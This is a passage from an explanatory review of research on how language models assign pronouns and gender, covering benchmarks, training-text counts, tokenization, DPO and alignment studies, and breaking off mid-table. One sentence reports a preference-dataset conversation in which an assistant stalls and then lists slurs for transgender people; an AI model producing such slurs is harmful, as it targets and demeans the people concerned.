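The index is a poor guide to which models keep to stated pronouns, because it averages seven scores and only one of them measures this. Three check whether changing the pronoun in a prompt changes the sentiment, toxicity or meaning of the continuation. Two concern the pronouns models choose for people with particular jobs, hobbies or traits, and the last is the maths test. GPT-4o ranked first of 22 models with 73 points out of 100, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku (71) and DeepSeek-V3 (70). GPT-2 (55) and Vicuna (49) came last. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score for keeping to stated pronouns but only 67 points overall, partly because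 it wrote "she" for most workers.

The pronoun score also rewards evenness more than accuracy:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + s/m)

Here m is a model's average accuracy over the 11 sets of pronouns and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the accuracy varies between them. If a model is right 20% of the time for every pronoun, s is 0 and the model gets a perfect score of 1. A second model might always be right with "he", "she" and "they" and be right half of the time with each neopronoun. Its average would be 64% and its standard deviation 22 points, so it would score only 0.74, although it is more accurate than the first model with every pronoun.

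### When the text mentions a second person

Each of these tests involves only one person, so a model can often succeed by repeating the only pronoun in the text. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues added a second person to rule this out in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024). In one item, an accountant has eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full". A taxpayer then needs coffee because "their day had started very early". The last sentence is about the accountant again, with a blank where "her" should go.

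The researchers tested 37 model versions, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, on the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe". When the text mentioned only the accountant, every model did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best reached 95%. Adding one sentence about the taxpayer lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, Llama 2 70B was right only 37% of the time. Two people who answered a sample of the same items each got 99.8% right.

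To find out why the models failed, Gautam and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model preferred for the last sentence on its own. They then classed errors as a return to that preference or a copy of the other person's pronoun, leaving out items in which the two were the same. Copying was the main error for most models. In models that read only from left to right, as nearly all chatbots do, copying's share of the errors rose with each added sentence to just under 85%. Larger models generally copied more and fell back on their own preference less. Stereotypes about accountants therefore explain only a small part of the failure, which resembles the copying that Kumar and colleagues found when a mechanic's pronoun was unstated.

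The results for "xe" are evidence against the idea that these models cannot handle rare words. No model preferred "xe" when given only the last sentence. But when the text mentioned one person and used "xe", the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 repeated it correctly 96% of the time, more often than it did singular "they". Each item needed the same grammatical form that the text had already used, so a model could answer correctly by copying it. In MISGENDERED, the opening statement gave between two and five forms of each pronoun, so it did not always include the form needed for the blank.

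The problem persists even with extra clues about gender. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) presents a German version, in which the noun usually indicates the right pronoun: a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and a male one "der Tierarzt". The seven models tested almost always matched "er" (he) and "sie" (she) to the noun when the text mentioned no one else. Mentioning a second person still lowered their accuracy sharply, and in most errors they again copied that person's pronoun. With gender-neutral nouns, the models almost never produced the German neopronouns "xier" and "en" unless the text had already used them.

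Mewes and colleagues write that Gautam found models that reason step by step before answering to be barely better than chance at keeping two people apart on the English test. They don't specify which models.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes inside ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. All ten predate 2026, so the findings may not apply to the newest models. Suppose a text calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she", and the model must next choose a pronoun for the technician. A model that has linked "they" to the technician will write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun will write "she", and one that follows the stereotype will write "he".

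The researchers ran a model on two texts, transferred part of its internal activity from one run to the other, and checked whether the answer changed as each of these explanations predicted. They found evidence of all three processes in every model they examined this way, and none dominated throughout. Together, the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' answers.

Repeating the latest pronoun was clearly separate from the other two processes. The link between the technician and the stated pronoun was much harder to separate from the stereotype, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that both rely on the same route for retrieving a job and a pronoun as a unit. If so, altering that part of a model to remove stereotypes might also damage its ability to use "they" for a technician who goes by "they".

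## How training text shapes the two-gender default

A base model has had no alignment training, so if it prefers "he" or "she" to "they", the preference comes from the text it learned to predict and from how its developers prepared that text. Researchers have proposed three causes. Writers use "he" and "she" for a named person far more often than singular "they". Neopronouns hardly appear. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split rare words into fragments, which may make those words harder to learn.

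Models may struggle with "xe" because neopronouns are rare in training text and tokenizers split them into pieces. This can't explain why a model writes "she" for Leslie instead of "they", which is one of the most common words in English and which tokenizers keep whole.

### Counting pronouns

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) counts pronouns in English Wikipedia as of March 2021. Hossain and colleagues counted the documents that contain each set of pronouns in three large text collections, C4, OpenWebText and the Pile. The first row below gives mentions and the others give documents, so figures can be compared only within a row.

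| Text | he | she | they | xe | ze | ey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 15 million | 4.8 million | 4.9 million | 4,500 | 7,400 | 2,900 |
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 769.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 15.8 million |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 13.5 million | 2,300 | 3,300 | 63,200 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 180.4 million | 133,400 | 177,200 | 2.2 million |

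"They" is more common than "he" in both C4 and the Pile, but base models use it less readily than "he" for Leslie. Many uses of "they" are plural, and the model has to predict the pronoun that follows one person's name. Suppose 1,000 sentences in a collection of text refer back to a single named person, and 550 use "he", 430 "she" and 20 "they". A model that learned these proportions would give "they" a probability of about 2% in such sentences, however many others used "they" for groups.

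None of the counts gives a separate figure for singular "they". Dev and colleagues say only that a large fraction of the uses in Wikipedia are plural, and Hossain and colleagues found plural uses among the top search results. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how people and organisations describe themselves on their websites, could not separate the two uses either. The claim that singular "they" is rare after a name therefore rests on general knowledge of English. It is very likely true, since the American participants in Gardner and Brown-Schmidt's experiments seldom wrote "they" for a named character, but none of these studies measured how rare it is.

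There is some evidence that an older model, BERT, had trouble telling singular "they" from plural "they". Dev and colleagues hid the pronouns in a set of sentences and trained one version of BERT to distinguish these two uses and another to distinguish "he" from plural "they". On new sentences that all had plural "they", the first version was right 67.7% of the time and the second 83.3%. The first version did worse even though the sentences with singular "they" came from a wiki about nonbinary people and the rest from Wikipedia, a difference that should have made its task easier.

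The counts for neopronouns have the opposite problem, because most of the words they include aren't pronouns. Dev and colleagues found that "Xe" in Wikipedia was mainly the name of an organisation and "ze" mainly a Polish word. In C4, the neopronoun "co" appears to occur in 172 million documents, but these include pages that use "CO" as the abbreviation for Colorado. *AboutMe* gives a better idea of real use. The researchers looked for pages that used at least two forms of a neopronoun and used them more often than the common pronouns, then checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 21 of 10.3 million pages qualified, or roughly one in 490,000. They consider this an undercount, but neopronouns would still be rare even if the true number were many times higher.

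A model trained on text that uses "xe" to mean things other than a pronoun learns those other meanings. Dev and colleagues examined GloVe, an older system that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. The words closest to "he" included "his", "man" and "himself", while those closest to "xe" were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py".

This also makes raw counts an unreliable predictor of a model's performance. Shan and colleagues attribute the order of difficulty in their test, from "he" and "she" through "they" to the neopronouns, partly to how often each appears in training data. That fits the large differences between the groups but not the differences among neopronouns. Among neopronouns, the models in Hossain and colleagues' test did best with "thon", "xe" and "ze", the three rarest of the eight in C4, whereas "thon" was among the hardest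 for the models Shan and colleagues tested.

Even for men and women, word counts in training text are only a rough guide to what a model will write. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns that contain a gender. They found "spokesman" 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, and "businessman" 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times. But Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already overrepresented women, compared with employment statistics, in nearly all of 84 occupations, even though a model trained on such text might be expected to make most workers men.

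Gadhia and colleagues also checked the example answers that OLMo 3's developers used in the next stage of training. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations they examined appeared mainly with men. Yet the model wrote about women even more often after training on these examples. Thaler and colleagues, whom they cite, found that an earlier OLMo model had exaggerated the links between jobs and gender in its training text. So models can exaggerate the gender proportions in their training text or depart from them altogether.

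### How a tokenizer splits "xir"

Most large language models use byte-pair encoding to divide text into tokens. It starts with single characters and merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, such as "h" and "e", into one token. It repeats this with the next most frequent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces.

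Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, show the result for the forms of "xe":

| Use | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | xe |
| Object | him | her | x + em |
| Before a noun | his | her | x + ir |
| On its own | his | hers | x + irs |
| Reflexive | him + self | her + self | x + ir + self |
| Average tokens per form | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A model that continues "Skyler lost" with "her keys" generates one token for the pronoun, but "xir keys" requires two, "x" and then "ir". The probability of "xir", like that of "nonbinary", is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

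A model that had learned "xir" well could give both of its tokens, "x" and "ir", a high probability, so multiplying the two probabilities need not make the word unlikely. But most of what a model has learned about these tokens has nothing to do with pronouns, because "x" also appears in algebra and in "x-ray", and "ir" appears inside many unrelated words. The tokens also don't link "xir" to "xe", which has a token of its own. "He" and "him" are separate tokens too, but training text uses them for the same person millions of times.

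Ovalle and colleagues tested how Pythia, a family of small open base models, handles pronouns. Without further training, the models almost never used "xe" for people whose stated pronoun it was, and they made basic grammatical errors with it. The smallest model chose the wrong form of "xe" 79% of the time, compared with 8% for "he". It also preferred an ungrammatical sentence with a word such as "the" or "those" before "xe" in 85% of cases. Models that made more of these errors with a pronoun also tended to use it less consistently, but this is only a correlation, and the pronoun's rarity alone could cause both problems.

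Their main experiment separates splitting from rarity. They took Wikipedia biographies and replaced "he" and "she" with "xe" in some of them. They then trained the smallest Pythia model further on these texts in two versions. One kept the original tokenizer, and the other had a new, whole token for each form of "xe". The table shows how often each version then used "xe" correctly:

| Share of biographies with "xe" | Original tokens | Whole tokens |
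|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 36.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 26.8% |

Both versions learned from the same biographies, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that splitting is harmful in itself. Within each column, quadrupling the number of biographies with "xe" brought no improvement. Rarity may still be harmful, because the experiment didn't test "xe" at the low frequencies most models learn from. Even the 10% version contained tens of thousands of biographies with "xe", whereas ordinary web text has almost none.

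The researchers also tried updating only the numbers that represent each token. With whole tokens and 10% of the biographies, the model used "xe" correctly 53.6% of the time, the best result for that amount of text. The rest of the network could evidently already handle pronouns and mainly lacked a usable representation of "xe". But the model still produced the wrong form of "xe" in 60% of cases, so using whole tokens did not teach it the pronoun's full grammar.

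A model can use neopronouns accurately even if its tokenizer splits them. According to Ovalle and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude also use byte-pair encoding. Tang and colleagues likewise describe fragmented neopronouns as a handicap, but they found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet used stated neopronouns almost without error.

### Hafner and colleagues' test of 16 base models

Hafner and colleagues tested how strongly base models connect words for gender with words for sex, and whether the models treat terms such as "nonbinary" as describing a person at all. The 16 models came from five families (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral) and had between 60.5 million and 70.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

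Each prompt mentioned one of ten sex characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is". Five were conventionally male (male, penis, prostate, testosterone and XY chromosomes) and five conventionally female (female, vagina, uterus, estrogen and XX chromosomes). The researchers measured the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. For comparison, they took the median probability of 47 random nouns that don't describe people, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse".

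For every prompt in every model, the most likely of the seven terms was "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama model and Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, matched the conventional pairing for all ten characteristics. The other five terms often ranked low even against the nouns. The largest T5 model consistently ranked all five below the median noun, and Mixtral did the same with "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues say in their summary for the public that this suggests "a fundamental failure to recognise these as valid human identities".

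The ranking of the top terms is weak evidence that a model has ruled out other genders. Suppose that out of 1,000 people whom writers describe as having testosterone, 970 are men, 15 are women and 15 are nonbinary. A model that had learned these proportions exactly would rank "a man" first, but so would a model that gave "nonbinary" no probability. The wording also favours the familiar terms, because many continuations can begin with "a man", while "a nonbinary person" isn't counted under "nonbinary" because it begins with "a".

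The comparison with nouns is also weaker than it looks, because a rare word has a low probability in almost any context. Suppose that "genderqueer" normally has a probability of one in a billion and that the testosterone prompt raises it to one in ten million, while "courthouse" stays at one in a million. The prompt has made "genderqueer" a hundred times more likely, but "courthouse" is still ten times more likely than "genderqueer". Hafner and colleagues chose nouns of similar length to the gender terms (9 to 13 letters), but did not match them for frequency or number of tokens. Their list includes everyday words such as "marketing" and "apartment" as well as rare ones such as "vibrissae" and "inglenook". A fairer test would compare the gender terms with equally rare words for people, or measure how much each prompt changes a term's usual probability.

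One of their own measures avoids this problem by comparing how likely the same term is after two matched prompts, such as testosterone and estrogen, so that the term's rarity cancels out. "A man" became more likely after most of the male characteristics and "a woman" after most of the female ones, and this pattern was more consistent in larger models. The other five terms were slightly more likely after the female characteristics in smaller models and showed no consistent pattern in larger ones. This is solid evidence that base models associate the words "man" and "woman" with bodily characteristics, but it doesn't show whether they treat those two as the only possibilities.

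A second set of prompts, such as "The person who is nonbinary has", tested the models on 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses. Compared with a prompt about a man, prompts with the five other gender terms consistently shifted the models more towards mental illnesses than towards physical ones. For "a woman", only the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models showed such a shift. Body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on perceived flaws in their appearance, was often among the illnesses whose probability rose most. The researchers warn that a medical system with these associations might attribute a transgender patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, because they did not compare the associations with actual rates of illness or test any diagnoses.

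### Does the association grow with model size?

Hafner and colleagues also combined the results for each model into a single score, meant to be above zero if the model follows the conventional pairing of sex and gender. For each of the ten characteristics, the printed formula takes the logarithm of the conventional term's probability and subtracts the logarithms of the other six. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of terms:

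Score = (1/7) × sum over ten prompts of [log P(conventional term) − sum of log P(each of the other six terms)]

The formula has one term on one side and six on the other, and the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. A model with no preference gives each term a probability of 1/7, which has a natural logarithm of −1.95. Each prompt therefore contributes −1.95 + (6 × 1.95), or about 9.7, and the score is 13.9, so a model with no preference would appear to have a strong conventional bias.

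The published scores can't have come from this formula. Mixtral ranked the conventional term as most likely for all ten prompts. In that case the formula cannot give less than 13.9 (or 6.0 with base-10 logarithms), but the published score is 3.22. The researchers probably averaged the six other terms before subtracting, so that a model that gave all seven terms equal probability would score zero. Neither the article nor its appendix explains the averaging, and the score chart's caption mentions six gender terms instead of seven. If they did average and used natural logarithms, Mixtral's 3.22 would mean that the conventional term was about 25 times as likely as a typical alternative. The lowest score they quote, 0.42 for the smallest T5 model, would mean that it was about 1.5 times as likely.

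Larger models tended to score higher. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that ordering the models by size also orders them by score. The model families also differed in their training text and methods, but within each of the five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest. If size made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 32. A relationship with size is therefore likely, although the exact scores are hard to interpret.

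Larger models generally predict text better, and text usually does connect testosterone with men, so larger models should associate the two more strongly. The stronger association may also partly reflect rare words, since a model that estimates the rarity of "genderfluid" more accurately would get a higher score. Hafner and colleagues say in their public summary that larger models often learn "stronger and more rigid associations". The evidence supports "stronger", but to show rigidity, the researchers would have had to give the models contrary information, such as a sentence about a nonbinary person with testosterone, and check whether their predictions changed.

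Tests that do state a person's pronouns have not shown that models generally get worse as they grow. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and performance. Larger OPT models were far better than smaller ones at using singular "they", while larger BLOOM models were slightly worse. The Pythia models that Ovalle and colleagues tested almost never used "xe" at any size. So a larger model may associate testosterone with men more strongly and also be better at calling a particular person "they".

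### Changing the text

Hafner and colleagues attribute their findings to stereotypes in internet text, but they did not examine or alter that text. Training a model on altered text tests cause more directly. Ovalle and colleagues did this for "xe", and Bartl and Leavy did it for "they".

Bartl and Leavy compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral nouns, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter". They combined these with an existing list to replace gendered nouns in news, web text and Wikipedia articles, then used software to change "he" and "she" to singular "they". In one example, "He told newsmen at the scene" became "They told reporters at the scene". They kept only the lines in which a noun had changed, about 514,000 tokens, and used them to train GPT-2, RoBERTa and Phi-1.5 further. All three models generally showed less gender stereotyping afterwards, though this alone is little evidence about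 whether they still assume two genders.

A later study, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025), measured the choice of pronoun itself, using pairs of sentences. The first sentence might mention a sportsman, a sportswoman or an athlete waiting on some steps. The second began "It was obvious that", and the study measured the probability that a model would continue it with "he", "she" or "they". It used 37 sets of nouns like these and 44 pairs of sentences.

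The unaltered models mostly matched the pronoun to a gendered noun. After a neutral noun such as "athlete", however, Qwen2.5, the largest model in the study, ranked "he" first, "she" second and "they" last, with "they" 88% less likely than "he". In the version of GPT-2 trained on the rewritten text, "they" became much more likely than "he" or "she", even after "sportswoman".

About half a million tokens of rewritten text, a tiny amount by the standards of language models, were enough to reverse the model's choice between "he", "she" and "they". This is the clearest evidence that training text controls that choice. The rewriting software had replaced "he" and "she" even where the original text made a person's gender clear, and the model did the same. Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer pronouns in future.

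The masculine preference remained in sentences about groups. In these tests, the first sentence mentioned sportsmen, sportswomen or athletes, and the second continued with "men", "women" or "people". After a neutral noun, Qwen2.5 ranked "people" first, but "men" was still three times as likely as "women". The retrained GPT-2 ranked "men" first, although its additional training was supposed to make neutral words more likely. It had learned to write "they" in place of "he", but this did not extend to groups of athletes, as one would expect if it had learned to replace one word with another. The researchers compared only a few words, so they cannot rule out that it had also learned something broader.

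Bartl and colleagues also tested a German model, with a different result. German writers have traditionally used masculine plurals for mixed groups, while activists have promoted forms such as "Tierärzt*innen" (vets of any gender). The model always gave "Männer" (men) the highest probability in the second sentence, even when the first used the feminine "Tierärztinnen". The inclusive forms made "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons) more likely, but never as likely as "Männer". In a small pilot where the model wrote its own continuation, it mostly kept to the gender of the first noun, often by repeating the noun.

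Retraining a finished model on new text shows that text can change the default, but not how much of the original default came from the shortage of singular "they". To measure that, researchers could train two models from scratch, one on the original collection and one on a copy that changes "he" and "she" to "they" only where the text gives no other sign of the person's gender. Comparing them would show how much the pronouns themselves contribute, and whether a model trained on many uses of "they" for people like Leslie would still default to "he" or "she".

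## What alignment training changes

Few people chat with a base model. Developers first put it through alignment training, which can change how often it writes "she" for Leslie even though its original training text stays the same.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Alignment training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests, pair each one with an answer they consider good, and train the model to predict that answer token by token. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

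SFT loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + ...]

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example answer. If the examples include polished notes that call someone named Leslie "she", the model becomes more likely to write "she". SFT uses only good answers, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

Developers then usually train the model on preferences. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that people choose between answers A and B with this probability:

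P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards mean an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A about 73% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to estimate these rewards and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the second model's estimates. Developers keep an unchanged copy of the language model from before this stage, the reference model, and define an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer has become since then:

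reward(x, y) = β × log[P_new(y | x) ÷ P_ref(y | x)]

The full expression has another term that depends only on the request, so it cancels out in any comparison of two answers to the same request. The constant β controls how close training keeps the new model to the reference model. The two models start out identical, so every reward starts at zero. Training then raises the reward of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

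Solving the formula for the new model's probability shows how a biased reference model can pass on its bias:

P_new(y | x) is proportional to P_ref(y | x) × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.60 to a version of the Leslie note with "she" and 0.10 to an otherwise identical version with "they". If the people comparing answers don't care about the pronoun, both versions have the same reward, and DPO leaves "she" six times as likely as "they".

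Even a mild preference for "they" could overturn a reference model's six-to-one bias toward "she". With β at 0.1, the two versions become equally likely once the reward for "they" is 0.18 higher (0.1 × log 6), which corresponds to people choosing "they" 54.5% of the time. If people chose it 60% of the time, "they" would become almost ten times as likely as "she". Real training doesn't fit preferences this perfectly, but the arithmetic suggests that when a bias survives DPO, the likelier reason is that few of the comparisons concerned it, rather than that the reference model's bias was too strong to change.

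### Sixteen models at four stages

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, tested whether alignment reduces negative portrayals of transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They used 16 models from a public collection, made up of four versions each of Pythia with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 and 13 billion. The four versions were the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO without SFT, and the model after both. The preference data came from three English datasets intended to make models helpful and harmless.

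In each prompt, a named person disclosed a gender, as in "Alex is genderfluid and", and the model continued the text. The researchers combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 forms of disclosure into 90,000 prompts and generated five continuations of each. A classifier then labeled each continuation's portrayal of the person as negative, neutral or positive.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between the share of negative portrayals for gender-diverse identities and the share for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl":

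| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Llama 13B had the smallest gap of the base models, and SFT more than tripled it. In Pythia 2.8B, DPO alone cut the gap by about a quarter, but the version trained with both SFT and DPO had about the same gap as the base model.

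Ovalle and colleagues write that DPO alone significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models, but their figures support this only for the two Pythia models. In Llama 7B, the gap fell by 0.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after (5.9 to 8.3 and 6.0 to 7.9) overlap almost completely. In Llama 13B, DPO alone more than doubled the gap. The intervals reflect only random variation among generated texts. Each combination has only one trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

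Simple inheritance can't explain the whole table either. If models only inherited the gap, it would stay roughly the same, but in Pythia 6.9B, DPO lowered it by 3.4 points when starting from the base model and raised it by 3.0 points when starting from the fine-tuned one. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from using preference data for SFT. The preferred answer in a pair may only be the less bad of the two, but SFT discards the rejected answer and trains the model to imitate the preferred one.

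The researchers found conversations in the data where this could matter. In one, a user asks for insults for transgender people, and the assistant first stalls and then lists slurs. They did not retrain any model without such conversations, so the explanation is untested. They also searched three datasets for words such as "transgender" and "non-binary" and found 1,043 texts in one, 250 in another and 12 in the third.

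A continuation that the classifier labels negative is not always hostile. The researchers read a sample of continuations that had gone from neutral to strongly negative after DPO, and the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. A story about someone losing a job through discrimination, for example, can be sympathetic.

A separate count of toxic language gives 42.3% for "genderfluid" and 0.1% for "man". These appear to be shares of all the toxic texts, since the figures for the seven identities listed add up to 99.3%. If so, 42.3% is not the proportion of texts about genderfluid people that were toxic.

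None of this measures the binary default. The prompts state the person's gender, so the models don't have to infer it. A model could write warmly about genderfluid people while still using "she" for everyone named Leslie. The gender-diverse group also includes terms such as "transgender" and "transmasculine", which many men and women use for themselves. In one of the study's examples, however, Llama 13B did assign a gender after DPO. It continued a text about a bigender person called Gentle with "afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her", although the prompt contained no pronoun.

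The models are also small and several years old, and current chatbots go through longer and different training. The study is good evidence that training for harmlessness can worsen a model's portrayals of gender-diverse people, but the size of the effect in these models is a poor guide to newer ones.

### What the rewards reveal

Ovalle and colleagues also looked for bias in the DPO rewards. They used WinoQueer, a set of stigmatising statements collected with the help of LGBTQ people, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work". They paired each statement with the same statement about cisgender people, making 15,600 pairs, and calculated which statement in each pair had the higher reward. They left out β, which doesn't affect which reward is higher.

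If DPO treated the groups alike, the statement about gender-diverse people would have the higher reward about half the time. These are the actual percentages:

| Model | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7 | 50.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama 7B | 83.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama 13B | 74.4 | 91.5 |

Seven of the eight models were significantly above 50%. But the reward measures only how much a statement's likelihood has changed from the reference model, so a statement with a higher reward hasn't necessarily become more likely. For example, if DPO makes the statement about transgender people ten times less likely and the one about cisgender people a hundred times less likely, the statement about transgender people has the higher reward. The gender-diverse statements also include some about "queer" and "LGBTQ" people, many of whom are cisgender men and women.

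The rewards are also a poor guide to what the models wrote. In three of the four rows, the version with the higher percentage in this table had the smaller gap in negative portrayals. The two measures were consistent only for Llama 13B, the case Ovalle and colleagues emphasise.

To find out whether the bias came from the reference model, they correlated that model's preference between the two statements with the choice implied by the rewards. The correlations were weakly positive for the Llama models, from 0.08 to 0.21, and zero or negative for the Pythia models, down to −0.37. They interpret a positive correlation as bias carried over from the reference model and a lack of correlation as a sign that it was not.

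This misinterprets the reward. If DPO left a model unchanged, the model would keep all of its reference model's bias, but every reward would be zero and there would be nothing to correlate. The correlation can detect whether DPO pushed a model further in the direction of its existing bias. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the same pairs would have tested inheritance directly. The argument that a biased reference model passes on its bias therefore rests more on the mathematics of DPO than on this analysis.

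### What developers test for

Developers are unlikely to extend their preference data to cover a bias that their tests don't reveal. Ovalle and colleagues therefore checked the public documentation of 15 model families that led Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. These included GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and three generations of Claude, so the check reflects practice around 2024.

Developers reported a standard test of bias towards social groups for only five of the 15 model families: Gemini Advanced, Mixtral and the three Claude generations. The standard tests for another four covered only truthfulness or toxic language. For three more, developers relied on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and the remaining three had no documented bias evaluation. Only Anthropic reported checking for bias in preferences, which DPO depends on.

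The bias tests mostly compared men and women. Discrim-Eval added a single category, "non-binary", and BBQ included transgender men and women. Rudinger and colleagues wrote Winogender's sentences with "they" as well as "he" and "she", so Ovalle and colleagues aren't quite right to class it as purely binary.

This fits Kotek's explanation for the ProText results, although companies may also run tests that they never publish.

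### OpenAI's study of users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) measured how a later part of alignment training affects stereotypes about men and women. They studied whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name, which it could access in about 15% of chats at the time. They took 1.1 million real requests and had the models answer the same request for a user with a typical woman's name and for one with a typical man's name.

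GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The researchers hid which answer belonged to which name, because GPT-4o had labeled almost any difference a stereotype when it was shown this information. On a sample of 50 pairs, its ratings correlated strongly (0.86) with those of human raters.

Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the reverse cases:

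Net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of pairs with the stereotype reversed

Suppose a chatbot recommends nursing half the time and medicine half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of paired responses to Mary and John, Mary gets nursing and John gets medicine, and in another 25% the reverse happens. The net rate, the difference between these two percentages, is zero, as it should be for a chatbot that ignores the name.

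Across a random sample of requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the newer models.

Eloundou and colleagues compared four finished models with their versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but before reinforcement learning, across 19 kinds of request. The finished models' rates were about a fifth as high. (The caption of their chart swaps the axes for the two stages, but the text makes the direction clear.) In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony both ask "What is 44:4". The earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

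OpenAI found an improvement, whereas in the Llama and Pythia models, DPO after SFT widened the gap in two cases and barely changed it in the other two. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different training data and measured different biases. OpenAI's comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show what that stage did, and the researchers acknowledge that other late adjustments may have contributed to the improvement.

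The measure would miss a binary default. A chatbot that wrote "he" for every unnamed doctor, no matter who asked, would score zero on it. The study used only men's and women's names and did not count how often the models wrote "they".

Its one result about pronouns is that when GPT-4o mini wrote stories, the main character was slightly more likely to be "she" if the user had a woman's name. GPT-4o compared pairs of stories and judged that the one written for the woman's name had more female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect of the name is small, as Van Koevering and Field also found for names in a sign-off. It is also uncertain, because GPT-4o agreed less closely with people about features of this kind than about stereotypes.

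### Counting pronouns before and after

Testing directly how alignment affects the binary default would require giving the same requests to a base model and its aligned versions, then counting "he", "she", "they" and answers without a pronoun at each stage. Neither OpenAI's study nor the one by Ovalle and colleagues did this. Gadhia and colleagues came closer when they found that OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after training on example answers, but that result concerns only the balance between men and women.

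Such a count could also show whether alignment training is the reason that models use "they" more often when the wording resembles a test.

### Teaching a model inclusive Polish

An experiment in Polish shows how far SFT can change a model's treatment of gender when the training examples are about gender. Polish nouns, adjectives and many verb forms carry grammatical gender, and writers traditionally use the masculine for men, for mixed groups and often for individual women. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that calls Ursula von der Leyen a German politician, using a feminine form of "German" but a masculine form of "politician".

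Researchers had annotators rewrite Polish texts, including laws, news and stories, in inclusive language. For example, "szli" (they walked, masculine) might become "szli i szły", which adds the feminine form. The researchers then fine-tuned several open models on 23,532 examples of this task. A model had to find the masculine words that referred to people in general, replace them and correct the grammar of the surrounding words, without changing masculine words that referred to actual men.

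The best model, Bielik-11B, went from almost complete failure to making most of the required changes. Precision is the share of a model's changes that matched the annotators' version, recall is the share of the annotators' changes that the model made, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
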